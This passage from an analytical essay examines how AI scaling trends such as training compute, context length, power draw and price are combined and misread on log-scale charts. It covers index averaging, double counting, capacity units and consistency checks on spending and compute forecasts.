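| 6× | 30× a year | 15 million× |

The totals span 2.4 orders of magnitude, much more than the entire rise in power draw, so effective compute needs its own panel with the range shaded.

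The sixfold estimate may also be too high for a chart of training methods. Reasoning models get part of their scores from extra computing while they answer, and counting only training compute attributes that part to software. The multiplication also assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, which is often untrue.

#### Compute times cheapness

Multiplying the compute line by the inverted price line gives a number with no sensible interpretation, because its unit would be FLOP per run times test performance per dollar. Models are getting both bigger and cheaper, so at 5× and 13× a year the product grows 65× a year, or about 75 billion-fold in six years.

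It also counts some of the same progress twice. Chip performance per dollar improves by 1.49× a year. Better chips let a developer afford a larger training run, which raises the compute line, and they make the finished model cheaper to run, which raises the price line. Their contribution to the product is therefore

1.49 × 1.49 ≈ 2.2

instead of 1.49. Software that keeps chips busier enters twice in the same way. So does some of the training compute itself, since developers can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to use.

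Replacing physical compute with effective compute makes the problem worse because better algorithms are then counted twice, once as training efficiency and again as lower prices. The product then grows 390× a year (30 × 13).

### Averaging the lines

The value of a single "AI scaling index" that averages the four lines would depend on the kind of average. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) examines this problem for computer speed tests, where each result was usually divided by that of a reference machine. It shows that such ratios need the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values.

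In a hypothetical comparison, model A took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has a context window of 200,000 tokens, while model B took 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has a window of 1 million tokens.

| | Model A as baseline | Model B as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's indices (compute, context) | 1 and 1 | 4 and 0.2 |
| Model B's indices (compute, context) | 0.25 and 5 | 1 and 1 |
| Arithmetic means | A 1.00, **B 2.63** | **A 2.10**, B 1.00 |
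| Geometric means | A 1.00, **B 1.12** | A 0.89, **B 1.00** |

The arithmetic mean puts whichever model is not the baseline far ahead. The geometric mean puts B ahead by a factor of 1.12 both times. It does so because the baseline values b₁ and b₂ come out as a common divisor:

√((x₁/b₁) × (x₂/b₂)) = √(x₁x₂) / √(b₁b₂)

Changing the baseline divides both models' averages by the same number, so their order and the ratio between them stay the same. On a log chart, the geometric mean is the average height of the lines.

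The choice of baseline also changes how much the arithmetic mean grows over time. From November 2023 to July 2025, the index rose from 98 to 4,900 for context, from 67 to 1,600 for compute and from 4 to 23 for power. Their arithmetic mean grew 39-fold, but the same data give 27-fold growth if November 2023 is the baseline. The geometric mean grew 19-fold with either baseline.

#### The weights are still arbitrary

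The geometric mean solves the baseline problem, but someone still has to decide how much each line should count. With equal weights, the latest values of the four lines average about 1,900. The average is about 570 if price is left out and about 210 if the list price of a leading OpenAI model replaces the constant-performance price, and none of these three results is more correct than the others.

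Averaging the four quantities with equal weights isn't neutral, because they aren't independent. Using more chips raises both training compute and power draw, so the average counts the number of chips twice.

A consumer price index weights each product by its share of household spending, so the weights are not arbitrary. No similar measure exists for the relative importance of a token of context and a watt of power.

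The geometric mean also doesn't measure how much a total bill changes. J. E. Smith made a similar argument about computer running times in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988). Suppose a company pays $1 for one task and $9 for another, and the first becomes ten times cheaper while the second stays the same. The geometric mean of the two improvements is 3.2×, but the bill falls only from $10 to $9.10.

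### What a tenfold rise means

Increases by the same multiple can differ greatly in cost and effect from one line to another. Ten times Grok 3's power draw would need a gigawatt site, which takes about two years to build. A longer context window sometimes needs only some extra training, and customers pay only for the text they send.

The quantities also differ in their effect on capability. Llama 4 Scout's context window of 10 million tokens is five times as long as Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but Scout scores lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 130.5 compared with 132.7 for the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

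Even the same multiple of compute doesn't always buy the same improvement:

| Step | Rise in training compute | Rise in ECI | ECI points per OOM of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Grok 3 | 17× | 12.9 | about 11 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 1.4× | 7.8 | about 50 |

The second step was much more productive, probably because xAI put so much of Grok 4's compute into reinforcement learning. The rates for the two steps differ almost fivefold, so extending the compute line does not give a single forecast of future capability.

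A combined chart also makes it easy to see causes that aren't there. The logs of context length and training compute have a correlation of 0.97 across the six dates from May 2020 to July 2025 used for sketching the lines. Any two series that mostly rise over the same five years will correlate strongly, so this figure can't show whether more compute produced longer context windows.

### Capacity in different units

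Growth in AI computing capacity depends heavily on the unit, even for the same chips over the same year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity of chips sold worldwide grew 2.6× when measured by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second, but 4.6× when measured by how well they can run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps.

The extra factor of 1.8 comes from parts of a chip that FLOP per second doesn't measure. To write each token, a chip fetches the model's parameters and the stored keys and values from memory. If a model is too big for one chip, the chips also have to pass results to each other. Faster memory and connections therefore let the hardware serve more agents without performing more operations per second. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes both in an index for comparing chips.

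If both rates lasted three years, capacity would grow 18-fold by one measure and 97-fold by the other. Other published figures vary for similar reasons:

| What "capacity" means | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data centres, in watts | 3× a year | 2024 and 2025 |
| OpenAI's data centres, in computing power | about 4× a year | 2024 and 2025 |
| Total stock of AI chips, in computing power | 3.3× a year | Since 2022 |
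| New AI chips each quarter, in computing power | 2.5× a year | Since 2024 |
| World's chips, in 8-bit operations | 2.6× | One year |
| World's chips, in ability to run agents | 4.6× | One year |

The two OpenAI rows come from Epoch AI and differ because newer chips do more computing per watt. The stock in Epoch AI's data has grown faster than the quarterly additions, partly because the period measured for the stock includes the 2023 surge.

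Watts matter to an electricity company, operations per second to someone planning a training run, and the inference measure to a company that sells access to agents. A chart labelled only "AI capacity" could accurately show growth anywhere from 2.5× to 4.6× a year, depending on the unit.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The price line shows what a fixed amount of performance costs, not how much anyone spends. Spending also depends on how much people buy:

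growth in spending = growth in quantity / growth in cheapness

If prices fall 13-fold in a year and customers buy 13 times as much, they spend the same as before. If they buy 52 times as much, they spend four times as much.

While AI has become cheaper, Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about 92-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3× a year.

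Dividing Anthropic's spending by the price line would be a mistake, because the spending covers training as well as inference, and the line tracks what customers pay. Chip performance per dollar, which improves 1.49× a year, is a better match. If Anthropic's suppliers passed on all of that improvement, its 4× yearly growth in spending would buy about 6× as much computing as the year before.

The pattern extends to the whole industry. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, though some of that money goes towards future capacity. Axios calls the combination of falling costs and rising spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox", after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal because people would find more uses for cheaper power. The comparison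 is plausible, but we can't tell from the spending figures how much of the extra demand comes from lower prices and how much from better models.

Spending within a single company can rise faster than any of the four lines. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the cost of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use, calculated at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, was roughly doubling every month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would mean a 4,096-fold rise.

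Prices for the best models could also rise while the price line keeps improving. In an analysis of a possible computing shortage, Epoch AI expects that demand for long-running agents would make frontier models more expensive, while everyday users would move to smaller ones. Those smaller models would soon match older frontier models, so the price of a fixed score could keep falling.

### How people misread log charts

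Many readers will misjudge the lines even on a correctly drawn chart. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,000 people in the United States a graph of COVID-19 deaths, randomly assigning half to a linear scale and half to a log scale. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the log group. The log group also made worse forecasts.

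The compute line is easy to misread in the same way. From November 2021 to November 2022, the index rose from 2.7 to 8.6, which takes up half the height of a tenfold increase on the chart. From November 2023 to November 2024, it rose from 67 to 160, which takes up less than two-fifths of that height. The second rise looks smaller, but it added about 16 times as much compute as the first.

Scientific training does not reliably prevent people from misreading log scales. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey completed by 623 members of the Ecological Society of America. The survey randomly showed each graph with either two linear axes or two log axes. On the overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the log graphs. On one question, 86% were correct with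 linear axes and 9% with log axes.

Those graphs had two log axes, which makes them harder to read than an indexed time chart with only one. The COVID-19 study is closer to an indexed time chart, but its readers had to compare absolute numbers, which suits a linear scale. Readers might have done better with the log scale on questions about growth rates.

Misreading a chart doesn't always change opinions. In a Canadian experiment, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that showing COVID-19 cases on a logarithmic rather than a linear scale did not affect citizens' support for confinement.

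Switching the AI chart to a linear scale would create a different problem, because the line for power draw would lie flat along the bottom. A better fix is to print the original values at both ends of each line, such as "4.8 MW" and "110 MW", and to label the gridlines "10 times 2020" and "100 times 2020" instead of using exponents. A note that each band represents a tenfold increase can go under the chart.

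### What a combined chart does well

Despite these problems, four separate charts would hide some useful information. A common log scale lets readers see at once that compute has outgrown power draw and that the context record stopped rising in 2025. On separate linear charts with different vertical scales, all four lines could fill the same height and appear to have grown equally.

Plotting the trends together also shows when forecasts contradict each other. If prices fall 13-fold a year and customers' spending grows 4-fold, usage must grow 52-fold. A forecaster who finds that unbelievable has to change the price or spending forecast. The link between power and compute allows a similar check on forecasts of electricity demand.

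Training costs provide an even stricter test. If training costs kept rising 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $490 million, and compute kept growing 5× a year, the largest run in July 2030 would cost

$490 million × 3.5⁵ ≈ $257 billion

A $257 billion training run would cost more than a third of what the largest cloud companies expected to invest in all of 2026. If the cost stayed at $490 million, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, or 1.49× a year. A forecaster who doubts that anyone will pay $257 billion for one run must therefore also forecast slower compute growth, unless chips start to improve much faster.
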